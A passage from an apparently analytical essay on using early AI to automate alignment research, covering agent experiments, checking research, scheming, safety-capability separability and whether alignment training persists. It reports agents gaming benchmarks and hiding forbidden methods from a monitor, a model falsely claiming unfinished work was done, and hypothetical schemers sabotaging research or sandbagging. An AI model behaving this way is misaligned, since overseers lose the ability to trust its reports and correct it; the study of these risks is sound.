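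| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
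| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of sticking to the truth | 26% |

More attempts didn't guarantee a better result. The agents reached 96% on reward hacking with only 44 methods, but tried 221 on sycophancy.

For every fault, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held up when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. An AI auditor also invented new situations and talked to the trained models for up to five turns, and the models behaved better than before on almost every fault. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Having several measures of the same fault seems to have been important, and people chose those measures after reading about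 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate.

The comparison with human researchers needs more care. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

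However, the people submitted their ideas without ever seeing a score, while the agents could look at their results and try again. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability check, and a second attempt might have fixed this. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because scores vary by chance, the best of that many will tend to look better than it is. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, and that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

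They also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference, so a lack of good ideas may no longer be what limits research on faults like these.

In the main experiment a strong model repaired much weaker ones, but an early AI would have to help align a successor stronger than itself. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this with Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on a general index of capability. They gave it an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with only 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet was trying to raise the score on the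 same audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers from the papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both.

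Two papers is a small sample, and authors may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. The questions were also about AI research in general. But the result fits Anthropic's description of Claude as better at running experiments than at choosing them. In Chen and colleagues' study, people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them.

Step 2 of the OpenAI argument treats matching people at alignment research as a single milestone. These studies suggest that AI will reach it for some parts of the research long before others. This helps the proposal in one way, because overseers can use an early AI on measurable faults before it matches people at the rest of the research. But, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, an unfamiliar fault has no benchmark, and neither does one that was too minor in earlier models for anyone to test. They also expect alignment to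 improve more slowly once the remaining faults show up only in work that takes an AI several days, since agents won't be able to try hundreds of remedies at half an hour each.

### Checking the research

Whether people can check research more easily than they can produce it (step 4) depends on the research. Carlsmith divides it into three kinds:

- In "number go up" research, the main question is whether a score improved. Much capability research is like this, and so is the work on the ten faults.
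- In "normal science", people have to judge whether an experiment was sound and what its result means, but they can run further experiments or check the mathematics.
- In "conceptual research", they can do neither in time to help, so they have to think about the argument and discuss it. Philosophy is the standard example.

The division depends on how people can check the work. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Within alignment research, he would count as conceptual any descriptions of how a future AI might go wrong, criticisms of methods that nobody can test yet, and overall arguments that a system is safe.

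People have a good record of settling questions in normal science and a poor one in philosophy, where they can disagree for centuries. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about automating experimental alignment research, and he suspects this is most of what people need to build an alignment MVP. People could then use large amounts of automated experimental work to find better ways to check conceptual alignment research.

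Overseers who can't judge a piece of research directly can assess whether to trust the process that produced it. Suppose they can mark physics problems at the two easiest levels but not at the third. They could train an AI on the easiest level and test it on the second. The results would give them some evidence about how it will do on the third. Tools for reading the AI's internals could add to this evidence.

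Most checking combines the two approaches, often without anyone noticing. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective assumes Bob couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the detail and consistency wouldn't show that the alibi was true.

AI can also help people check research by splitting it into smaller parts or debating its weak points in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this can make up for every lack of expertise. A large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't judge a new result in string theory, however well an AI divided up the work. But people only need to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

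Leike's general point about checking also has an exception. A researcher can usually check whether a gap that an AI points out in an argument is real, but she has no easy way to confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing. A safety argument depends on that second kind of claim.

Bowkis and colleagues think that AI-generated safety research could be badly misleading even if no AI intends to deceive anyone. They are concerned about "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An AI that learns from this judgement will learn its errors too. Training also favours work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

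Some of these mistakes may be unlike any a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for hidden goals under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested might see it. Reviewers can easily correct this once they notice it, but they may not think to look for it. Current models also misreport their work. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished.

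Even if every paper is correct, people can combine their results incorrectly. Suppose overseers initially think a new AI has a 50% chance of having a hidden goal. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI has no hidden goal. If the papers are independent, the odds against a hidden goal become 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1, so the chance of one is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that they are worthless if it is false. If the overseers still think there is a 10% chance that it is false, the chance of a hidden goal is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5%, which is roughly fifty times higher than 0.1%. These numbers are invented. The problem is likely to be worse when copies of one model write all the papers, because the copies share the same training and may share blind spots.

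Scientists often make errors like this, and later work usually corrects them. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because they might discover an error only after releasing a dangerous AI. Carlsmith agrees that the stakes are different, since a company can try again if a mistake in capability research spoils a training run.

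Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is relatively safe to automate because they use benchmarks, not a fallible person's judgement, to test whether a remedy works. This is a fair defence of their experiment. But people still had to decide that the benchmarks measured the right thing, and someone would have to decide what a good result implies about a much more capable model. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about those judgements.

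Overseers could study the problem while AI is still weak by giving agents research questions that people have answered since the agents' training ended, which is close to what Kirgis and colleagues did. They could also have one team of AIs hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many another team finds. Commercial pressure may help too, because companies want AI that does reliable work in biology and engineering, where work is also hard to check. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but worries that solutions could arrive too late if companies automate capability research first.

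### If the AI researcher is not on our side

All of this becomes harder if an AI is "scheming", meaning that it secretly and strategically pursues a goal of its own. Such an AI could put deliberate errors into its research, or underperform on purpose while letting people think it was doing its best. Code review may catch most of a programmer's honest mistakes but still miss a flaw the programmer deliberately hid.

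Experimental research offers some protection against sabotage, because people can repeat an experiment. But an AI that designs the experiment could choose conditions in which a dangerous model looks safe. Sabotage would be even harder to detect in a conceptual argument, because there is no experiment to repeat.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, having reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the monitor (some attempts did more than one of these). None of the winning methods involved cheating. This looks more like gaming a test than plotting against the researchers, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard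 to avoid detection, so the count might miss cheating by an AI that was.

Carlsmith sees three ways to proceed:

- The first AIs good enough to do the research may not be schemers. He thinks this is plausible if they resemble current models, which he doubts are scheming.
- If they would be schemers by default, overseers may be able to detect or prevent it.
- Overseers could use a scheming AI anyway, but only for work they can check thoroughly, and with strict limits on what else it can do.

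He finds the last option frightening and would rather look for another plan, such as slowing down capability research. If overseers had to use a schemer, they should aim to get enough research out of it to replace it with an AI they could trust.

### Whether a useful AI is already too dangerous

Leike and his co-authors acknowledged the most serious objection to their plan, which is that the weakest AI that could meaningfully help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it properly first. People would then have to solve much of the problem before they could get any help with it. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have long made similar arguments. The alignment researcher John Wentworth mocked such plans in a 2022 post called "Godzilla Strategies", comparing them to sending Godzilla to fight a larger monster, which harms Tokyo whichever monster wins.

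One reason to believe the objection is that alignment research requires thinking about human psychology, strategy and computer security, subjects that would also help an AI that wants to escape control. Some people also hold that any AI capable of serious science would start to reflect on what it really wants, and would turn against people if that differed from what they want. Carlsmith calls this view "if science then scheming".

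He replies that language models already encounter the dangerous topics in ordinary training. Alignment research might make them engage with these topics substantially more, but he thinks the extra risk is worth taking. He also questions whether a useful research AI needs long-term goals of its own. The field aims at a distant result, but each AI could work on a short, limited task. This seems right for running experiments. Somebody still has to judge whether all the pieces add up to a safe system, though, and the argument is less convincing for that job.

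Carlsmith also expects that an AI able to take control from people would be able to do alignment research as well as the best experts. It would eventually need to, because it would want its successors to share its goals. If so, AI becomes useful for alignment research no later than it becomes able to take over, and probably somewhat earlier. But an AI might be very good at hacking and manipulation and only mediocre at science, just as some dictators have gained power without being good at science. Even if Carlsmith is right, the period in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous could be short.

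The experiments of 2026 partly answer the objection. Claude agents found remedies for measurable faults while people could still inspect their work and stop them, so AI can give at least some useful help before it is too dangerous to use. Nobody has shown the same for conceptual research, which the people who take the objection most seriously tend to see as the main difficulty. Early AI could do a large part of the work if Carlsmith is right that an alignment MVP needs mostly experiments, but if it needs new ideas that no experiment can check, people may have to supply most of them.

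Carlsmith suggests that critics mostly don't object to AI doing alignment research as such, but think people have to make more progress on alignment themselves before they can trust the help. This disagreement about order also bears on the order of the three abilities. Overseers can already use an AI they don't fully understand to search for remedies that a good test can check. Before they rely on its judgement about whether a more powerful AI is safe, they need to be able to read its reasons or know in some other way that it isn't misleading them.

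## Whether these abilities can be improved apart from general capability

Premise 3 is that developers can improve an AI's value understanding, self-transparency and skill at alignment research more than they improve its general capability. If they can't, every month of safety work also brings the AI closer to the point where overseers can no longer correct it, and the order of the work makes little difference.

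Calling two abilities separate can mean three different things:

- They differ in meaning. Predicting what a person wants isn't the same as writing fast code, just as height isn't the same as vocabulary.
- They vary independently across existing models, so a model's general capability tells you little about how well it understands values.
- Some intervention, such as a set of training examples, raises one ability in a particular model without raising the other by as much.

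Premise 3 needs only an intervention that improves these abilities apart from general capability, even if the two rise together across models. Among schoolchildren of all ages, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a lesson can teach children new words without making them taller. Most of the measurements compare abilities across models, because researchers can do this by testing models that companies have already released.

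A simple formula puts a number on how well an intervention separates two abilities:

separability = 1 − (gain in general capability / gain in the chosen ability)

One way to compare the gain in an ability with the gain in general capability is to divide each by the standard deviation of existing models' scores on that test, which measures how widely the scores are spread. A separability of 1 means that general capability did not change, and 0 means that it rose as much as the ability did. Separability is negative if general capability rose more than the ability, and above 1 if it fell. Because separability depends on the training method, an ability's separability is the figure for the best known method that also produces a useful gain.

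Suppose five models score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on general capability, and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test of whether they admit to taking shortcuts. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so the abilities don't vary independently across these models. A laboratory then trains the middle model on examples of honest admissions, which raises its honesty score from 50 to 66 and its capability score from 40 to 42. Both sets of scores have the same spread, so the points are comparable, and the separability is 1 − 2/16, or about 0.88. If the laboratory had built the next larger model instead, both scores would have risen by 10 points, and the separability would have been zero.

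A researcher who saw only the original five models might have wrongly concluded that nobody could raise honesty without raising capability. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that the two can be improved separately because they are unrelated across models. They might be unrelated only because companies train their models differently, while every known way of making a given model more honest also makes it more capable.

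### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. For language models, their method had four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
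2. They combined the 12 scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis. This gives each benchmark a weight, choosing the weights that make the models' totals differ from one another as much as possible. The single score captured about 71% of the variation in the original 12.
3. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, arranging the results so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
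4. They ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched (Spearman's correlation). The result is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

For example, suppose the two rankings of five models agree except that the top two models are swapped, and so are the bottom two. Four models are each one place out, so *D*, the sum of the squared differences in rank, is 4. The formula for the rank correlation is 1 − 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models. Here that is 1 − 24/120, or 80%, close to what the researchers found for ETHICS, the test of everyday moral judgement.

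The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a higher correlation looks much like another capability benchmark. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
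| MT-Bench | Gives replies of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −66.8% |
| WMDP (chemical) | Knows less that would help with chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP (cyber) | Knows less that would help with cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP (biological) | Knows less that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

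A model's capability nearly determined its rank on ETHICS, which measures value understanding in ordinary cases, and so did the computing power used to train it (81.6%). TruthfulQA seems to test mostly factual knowledge, despite sounding like a test of honesty. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, more often telling users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of behavior may not, which is close to the difference between value understanding and value adoption. They also warn against assuming that this distinction holds for a new benchmark without measuring it.

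Safety scores for dangerous knowledge correlate with general capability as strongly as ETHICS scores do, because a model that knows more biology also knows more that a weapon-maker could use. The correlation is negative only because the researchers count ignorance of these subjects as safer, so it doesn't show that dangerous knowledge is independent of capability.

How strongly calibration correlates with general capability depends on how calibration is measured. Calibration is a small part of self-transparency. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The researchers compared two measures of calibration with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The root mean square calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of just 20.1% with accuracy on the test. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%.

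The Brier score adds a second quantity to the calibration error. In a simplified form, this quantity is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy. Suppose one model always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, and another always says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets a better (lower) score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The difference comes entirely from how much each model knows. A laboratory that used Brier scores to compare its models' calibration could therefore report progress on self-knowledge when it had only trained a bigger model.

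Ren and colleagues left out the rest of transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their figures are also out of date, since they tested models from the generation of Llama 3 and Mixtral.

### Later checks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the study. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held both for models from before October 2024 and for later ones, so the link between ethics scores and capability wasn't limited to the models of 2024.

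In tests of refusal, by contrast, models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and neither tendency simply followed capability. This suggests that developers choose how cautious a model is largely independently of how capable they make it.

Desai and colleagues also found reasons to distrust the correlations. Scoring method, such as whether another language model grades the answers, was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks correlated with each other. ETHICS has fixed right answers, as most capability benchmarks do, so part of its correlation with them may come from the format. Some benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" might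 be prejudiced or might have reasoned badly, and accuracy on BBQ did correlate more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

Correlations can also change with the set of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents at work and judge whether the agent did anything unsafe. General knowledge correlated at 0.85 with the share of harmless records a model correctly cleared in their first nine models, but at only 0.16 in 20 models. With a score that also counted the unsafe records a model caught, the correlation for the same 20 models was 0.71. Ren and colleagues tested 26 models, so their very high correlations are probably more reliable than their middling ones.

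Wang and colleagues found large differences in safety between models from different developers that were about equally knowledgeable. Mistral-Large and Amazon's Nova-Pro scored 44.0% and 46.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, Nova-Pro scored 0.75 for safety and Mistral-Large only 0.24. But the top score of 0.89 went to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models in the comparison. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

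A broader test of behavior gives a result in between. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many with several turns, in which behaving well has a downside, such as admitting an error or disappointing a user. Models that did well on one of the 37 behaviors measured tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 60% of the variation. For the 19 models that also had a score on a general capability index, the correlation between this factor and capability was 0.72. Squaring the correlation shows that about 52% of the variation in this factor was associated with measured capability, leaving nearly half that was not.

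Model size wasn't decisive, since Mistral Large 3 came last of the 24 models, one place below Mistral Small 3.2. Petrova and Burden also cite MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy, as showing no correlation between honesty and general capability. By contrast, the correlation for TruthfulQA was 81.2%.

Differences between developers suggest that training choices matter but don't prove it, because they also differ in data, design and much else. To show that an intervention improves one ability independently of another, researchers have to apply it to a model and measure both abilities before and after.

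### When safety work makes models stronger

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety researchers first measure how much a method advances its safety goal, then measure its effect on things that go along with general capability, such as accuracy at recognising ordinary images. They call any gain in the second measurement a "capabilities externality", or spillover.

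They offer researchers a looser and a stricter standard. The looser one is to improve the balance between safety and capability. The stricter one, for more cautious researchers, is to keep side effects on capability minimal. Suppose a method adds 10 points of safety and 4 of capability, when the next larger model would have added 10 of each. The method improves the balance, with a separability of 0.6, but fails the stricter standard.

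Their example of success is anomaly detection, in which a model recognises that an input is unlike anything in its training. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model more accurate. In this case, researchers can improve one ability alone even though the two tend to go together across models.

Learning from human feedback is much harder to separate from general capability. People compare a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This teaches it to be polite and to refuse some harmful requests. But people also prefer working code and accurate summaries, so the same training rewards competence. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that what developers call "human values" are often just preferences about how well a model does a task, and that users prefer smarter models.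 The 78.7% correlation for MT-Bench is consistent with this.

It is harder to say how much of the gain is new capability. A model with only pretraining may be able to write a program but, when asked for one, add more text to the request instead of answering it. Feedback teaches it to use the skill when someone asks. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without chat training scored higher on MT-Bench than many models with it, which suggests that much of the ability was already there. For the proposal, though, an early AI that applies its skills more reliably is more powerful, even if the skills aren't new.

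Developers could reduce this spillover by comparing replies that contain equally good code but differ in how well they serve the user. For example, one reply might carry out her instruction literally, while the other includes a warning that doing so would delete her only copy of a file. Preferring the second reply teaches the model about what she wants and very little about programming. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly suggest modelling lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences about tasks. Some spillover would remain, because general capability includes persuasion, and understanding what people care about helps a model persuade them.

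Interpretability is the work of reading a network's internals. A tool that reads activations can leave the model unchanged, but the findings may help people build a more capable model later. If researchers found that a model kept losing track of one step in long calculations, the finding would help overseers judge the model's reliability and help engineers fix the problem. The before-and-after test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would miss this gain in capability, because it would appear later in a different model, perhaps at a different company. How large this effect has been is an open question. A laboratory can limit it by keeping some findings private, but then other laboratories can't use them for safety.

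Skill at alignment research overlaps most obviously with general capability. Writing an experiment, finding out why it failed and judging whether a result is due to chance take the same skills whether the experiment is meant to make a model more honest or more capable. Ren and colleagues found the same overlap in research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AIs whose work people can't fully check. Scores on two datasets often used in such experiments had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability. In their view, many of the methods presented as scalable oversight were general improvements in question answering.

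### Whether safety work can avoid spillover

One objection to the stricter standard is that some of the most useful safety work can't meet it. Training with human feedback, for example, clearly improved capabilities as a side effect, but it also produced models that mostly do what users intend. Some researchers add that they need more capable models to study certain long-term problems at all.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that researchers can work on plenty of neglected safety problems without advancing general capabilities. More than enough people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger models and then study those. They are also sceptical of teams that say they must race ahead because their motives are the purest. They doubt that a team could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

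This is good advice for a university group whose work has little effect on the pace of the field. It doesn't help the laboratory in the proposal as much, because it is one of the "others" who build the stronger models. If the laboratory waits for someone else to supply the capability, it relies on a rival to take the risk. The looser standard suits it better, provided it counts all the capability it gains and doesn't just label the work as safety.

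Ren and colleagues conclude from their results that if a safety property improves whenever models get bigger, researchers should work on something else, because future models will have it anyway. This seems right for ordinary moral judgement, since the leading models already match the majority verdict about as often as people match one another. But the argument doesn't address when a property will develop, which is what the proposal is about. If a property improves only in step with capability, it develops at the same time as the danger, and overseers may have no time to use it. Everyday value understanding happened to develop while models were still weak, but that gives little assurance that harder kinds, such as predicting what people would endorse on reflection, will also develop early.

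### Drexler's services

A developer could try to build the separation into the design instead of looking for training methods with little spillover. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing some kind of task, rather than as a single mind pursuing a goal. He called this comprehensive AI services.

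In his slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler argues that AI research and development is a set of tasks, and that as developers automate them, AI technology improves itself. The eventual result is a collection of services that covers everything people might want done, including developing new services. The collection is then as general as any single superintelligent agent, although no one part of it has to be. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler said that agents still have a place in this picture as useful products, but not as its centre.

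*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A model of human approval could be one such service. Suppose a city asks an AI to design a new bus network. A planning service produces ten designs, a second service predicts how residents would feel about each one, and a third estimates the costs. Officials then choose a design. The approval service doesn't design anything, and it stops after making its ten predictions.

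In this arrangement, a laboratory could improve the approval service's understanding of values without changing the planner. But the approval service also has to understand the designs. To predict that residents will resent losing a direct bus to the hospital, it must work out from a timetable that they would lose it, which takes much of the same knowledge and reasoning as planning. Improving the approval service may therefore also improve its ability to plan.

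Developers have since adopted something like Drexler's division of labour, but with general-purpose models instead of narrow systems. The 2026 experiment on ten common faults divided its work among separate AIs with limited time and computing. These were general-purpose language models, any of which could have planned or written code for a very different purpose. Giving each AI a limited job and limited access makes such a system easier to supervise. It doesn't separate the abilities, since improving the underlying model would improve every role it plays.

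### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes separating understanding from agency instead. They want to develop a "Scientist AI" that is very good at understanding the world but doesn't pursue goals as an agent does. The main uses they propose are helping human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and acting as a guardrail on agents that other people build.

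The Scientist AI might serve as a guardrail for an agent that manages a company's computers. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a set of old backups. Before the command runs, ordinary software queries the Scientist AI for the probability that the deletion would cause serious harm. If the probability is above 1%, the software blocks the command and calls a person. The Scientist AI only estimates the probability, and it gains nothing if the deletion goes ahead.

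This would separate understanding from agency, but not from capability in general. A Scientist AI that could speed up science would need to know a lot about chemistry, software and people, and anyone with access to it could use that knowledge. If the design works, it would avoid creating an AI with a hidden goal of its own. It therefore answers premise 1 more than premise 3, because the AI would become more capable but would have no motive to resist correction.

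The usual objection is that anyone can turn a strong predictor into an agent. It takes only a short program:

1. Ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve some goal.
2. Carry out the action.
3. Tell the predictor what happened.
4. Repeat until the goal is achieved.

The predictor still only answers questions, but the program as a whole pursues a goal, and better predictions make it more effective at doing so. Language models are a reason to take this seriously, since they start out as text predictors and developers have turned them into agents.

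A defender can answer that a predictor with no goals won't write the loop unprompted, so the danger comes from people, and a laboratory can control which people have access. This seems a fair reply to the worry that an AI will turn against its overseers. It is much weaker against the worry about competition, because a company with an excellent predictor would be under pressure to turn it into an agent and sell it. Removing agency would also make the AI less useful for alignment research. The agents in the 2026 experiments were useful largely because they ran hundreds of experiments by themselves, whereas a Scientist AI could only suggest experiments for people or another AI to run.

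The design was still in development in the second half of 2026. In July, LawZero (2026), the organisation working on it, announced in *LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA* that the chip company NVIDIA was donating computing resources. LawZero said these would be essential for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale, but it gave no test results. Experiments are therefore still needed to show whether a system can be an excellent scientist without being an agent.

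### How separable each ability is

Value understanding can be only partly separated from general capability. On ordinary cases it rises closely with capability, but disputed cases look more promising. Russo and colleagues brought models' verdicts 64% closer to the human split by changing only the prompt, which doesn't alter the network and so can't have made the model more capable in general. Training on examples that show when people disagree would probably also add fairly little general capability, because the model already has much of the knowledge but doesn't use it. Predicting what people would endorse after long reflection is probably the hardest part to separate, because following an argument to its conclusion is a general skill.

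Of the three abilities, self-transparency is the most separable from general capability, although the evidence varies with the kind of self-transparency. Tools that read a network from outside can improve while the network stays the same. Training models to give checkable answers has tended to reduce their accuracy rather than make them more capable. Honesty about shortcuts and confidence that matches accuracy both seem to depend much more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. Ren and colleagues found, for instance, that calibration was worse in chat models than in models without chat training. Accurate introspection is the likely exception. The most capable models Lindsey tested were the best at noticing planted thoughts, but later training also made a large difference, so it isn't clear how far developers could improve introspection in a weaker model.

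Skill at alignment research can barely be separated from general capability, at least for experimental work. No study has shown a way to make an AI much better at this kind of research without making it better at AI research in general, and the skills overlap so much that such a result would be surprising. A laboratory can still control what the skill is used for. The Claude agents that found remedies for ten faults did alignment research because people gave them alignment problems. For this ability, premise 3 is probably false as stated, and the proposal works better as advice to use an early AI's existing research skill on alignment, rather than train it to be a better researcher in the hope that only alignment will benefit.

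## Whether what is taught first survives later training

Premise 4 is that what an early AI learns about values, transparency and alignment research survives the training that later makes it more powerful. Every stage of training adjusts the same weights, so a later stage could build on an earlier one or overwrite it. A student nurse who learns in her first week to check a patient's name before giving a drug will include that check in every procedure she learns later, but she will probably forget her school French if she never uses it.

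Some abilities in the proposal are more likely to survive later training than others. Later training usually gives a model plenty of practice at research and at working out what people mean, so those skills should mostly last. Readable reasoning is more fragile, because reinforcement learning can erode it. Value adoption may be fragile too. Most experiments on persistence measure something closer to adopting values than to understanding them, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

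### The pull of pretraining

Developers use far more data in pretraining than in the fine-tuning meant to align a model. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this imbalance makes alignment easy to undo. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into fewer bits, so they use compression to measure how well a model fits each set of data. They then examine how this fit changes when the model gets a little further training on something else.

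According to their theorem, the model's fit to each dataset worsens at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a weak one, joined end to end. When the pair is pulled, the weak spring does nearly all the stretching.

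Ji and colleagues expected a model to move back towards its earlier behavior more easily than it had moved away. To test this, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained the earlier versions on the later versions' answers and the later versions on the earlier versions' answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower training error than the reverse, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

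They also expected that a model with more alignment training would lose the effect faster, which they call "rebound". They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe examples started out safest but deteriorated fastest after a small number of unsafe ones. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

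This would seriously weaken premise 4 if it applied to ordinary capability training, but the rebound experiments trained models on the exact opposite of the first lesson, which a laboratory wouldn't do to make its model better at coding. The theorem also treats a model as if it had compressed all its data together, so it accounts for how much data each lesson has but not the order in which the lessons were taught. If it is right, developers should put lessons about values into pretraining, where they would be part of the large body of data that models tend to revert to. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some training examples trigger more reversion than others, so developers may be able to leave out the worst of them.

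### Safety lessons at different times

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing directly. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To create the safety lessons, they had another language model rewrite harmful passages from the internet, keeping the useful facts while explaining the danger. It turned the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some versions, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful text.

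One model got these lessons from the start of pretraining, others got them after 20% or 60% of it, and a control model never got them. Each model was trained only on safe text until its lessons began, so the delayed models gained general knowledge before they learned about harm. Most developers instead train on everything and add safety later.

The researchers measured how often the models went along with harmful requests or completed harmful text, first after pretraining, then after chat training, and finally after further training on school mathematics. The last measurement is the closest test of premise 4, because the mathematics training was unrelated to safety but could still have weakened it.

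With ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models after both pretraining and chat training. The control model was the least safe after pretraining, so keeping harmful text away from a model doesn't by itself teach it to avoid harm. The paper is inconsistent about which start was best after the mathematics training. The main text gives about 20%, the overall summary gives 20% or 60%, and the chart caption gives 0% or 20%.

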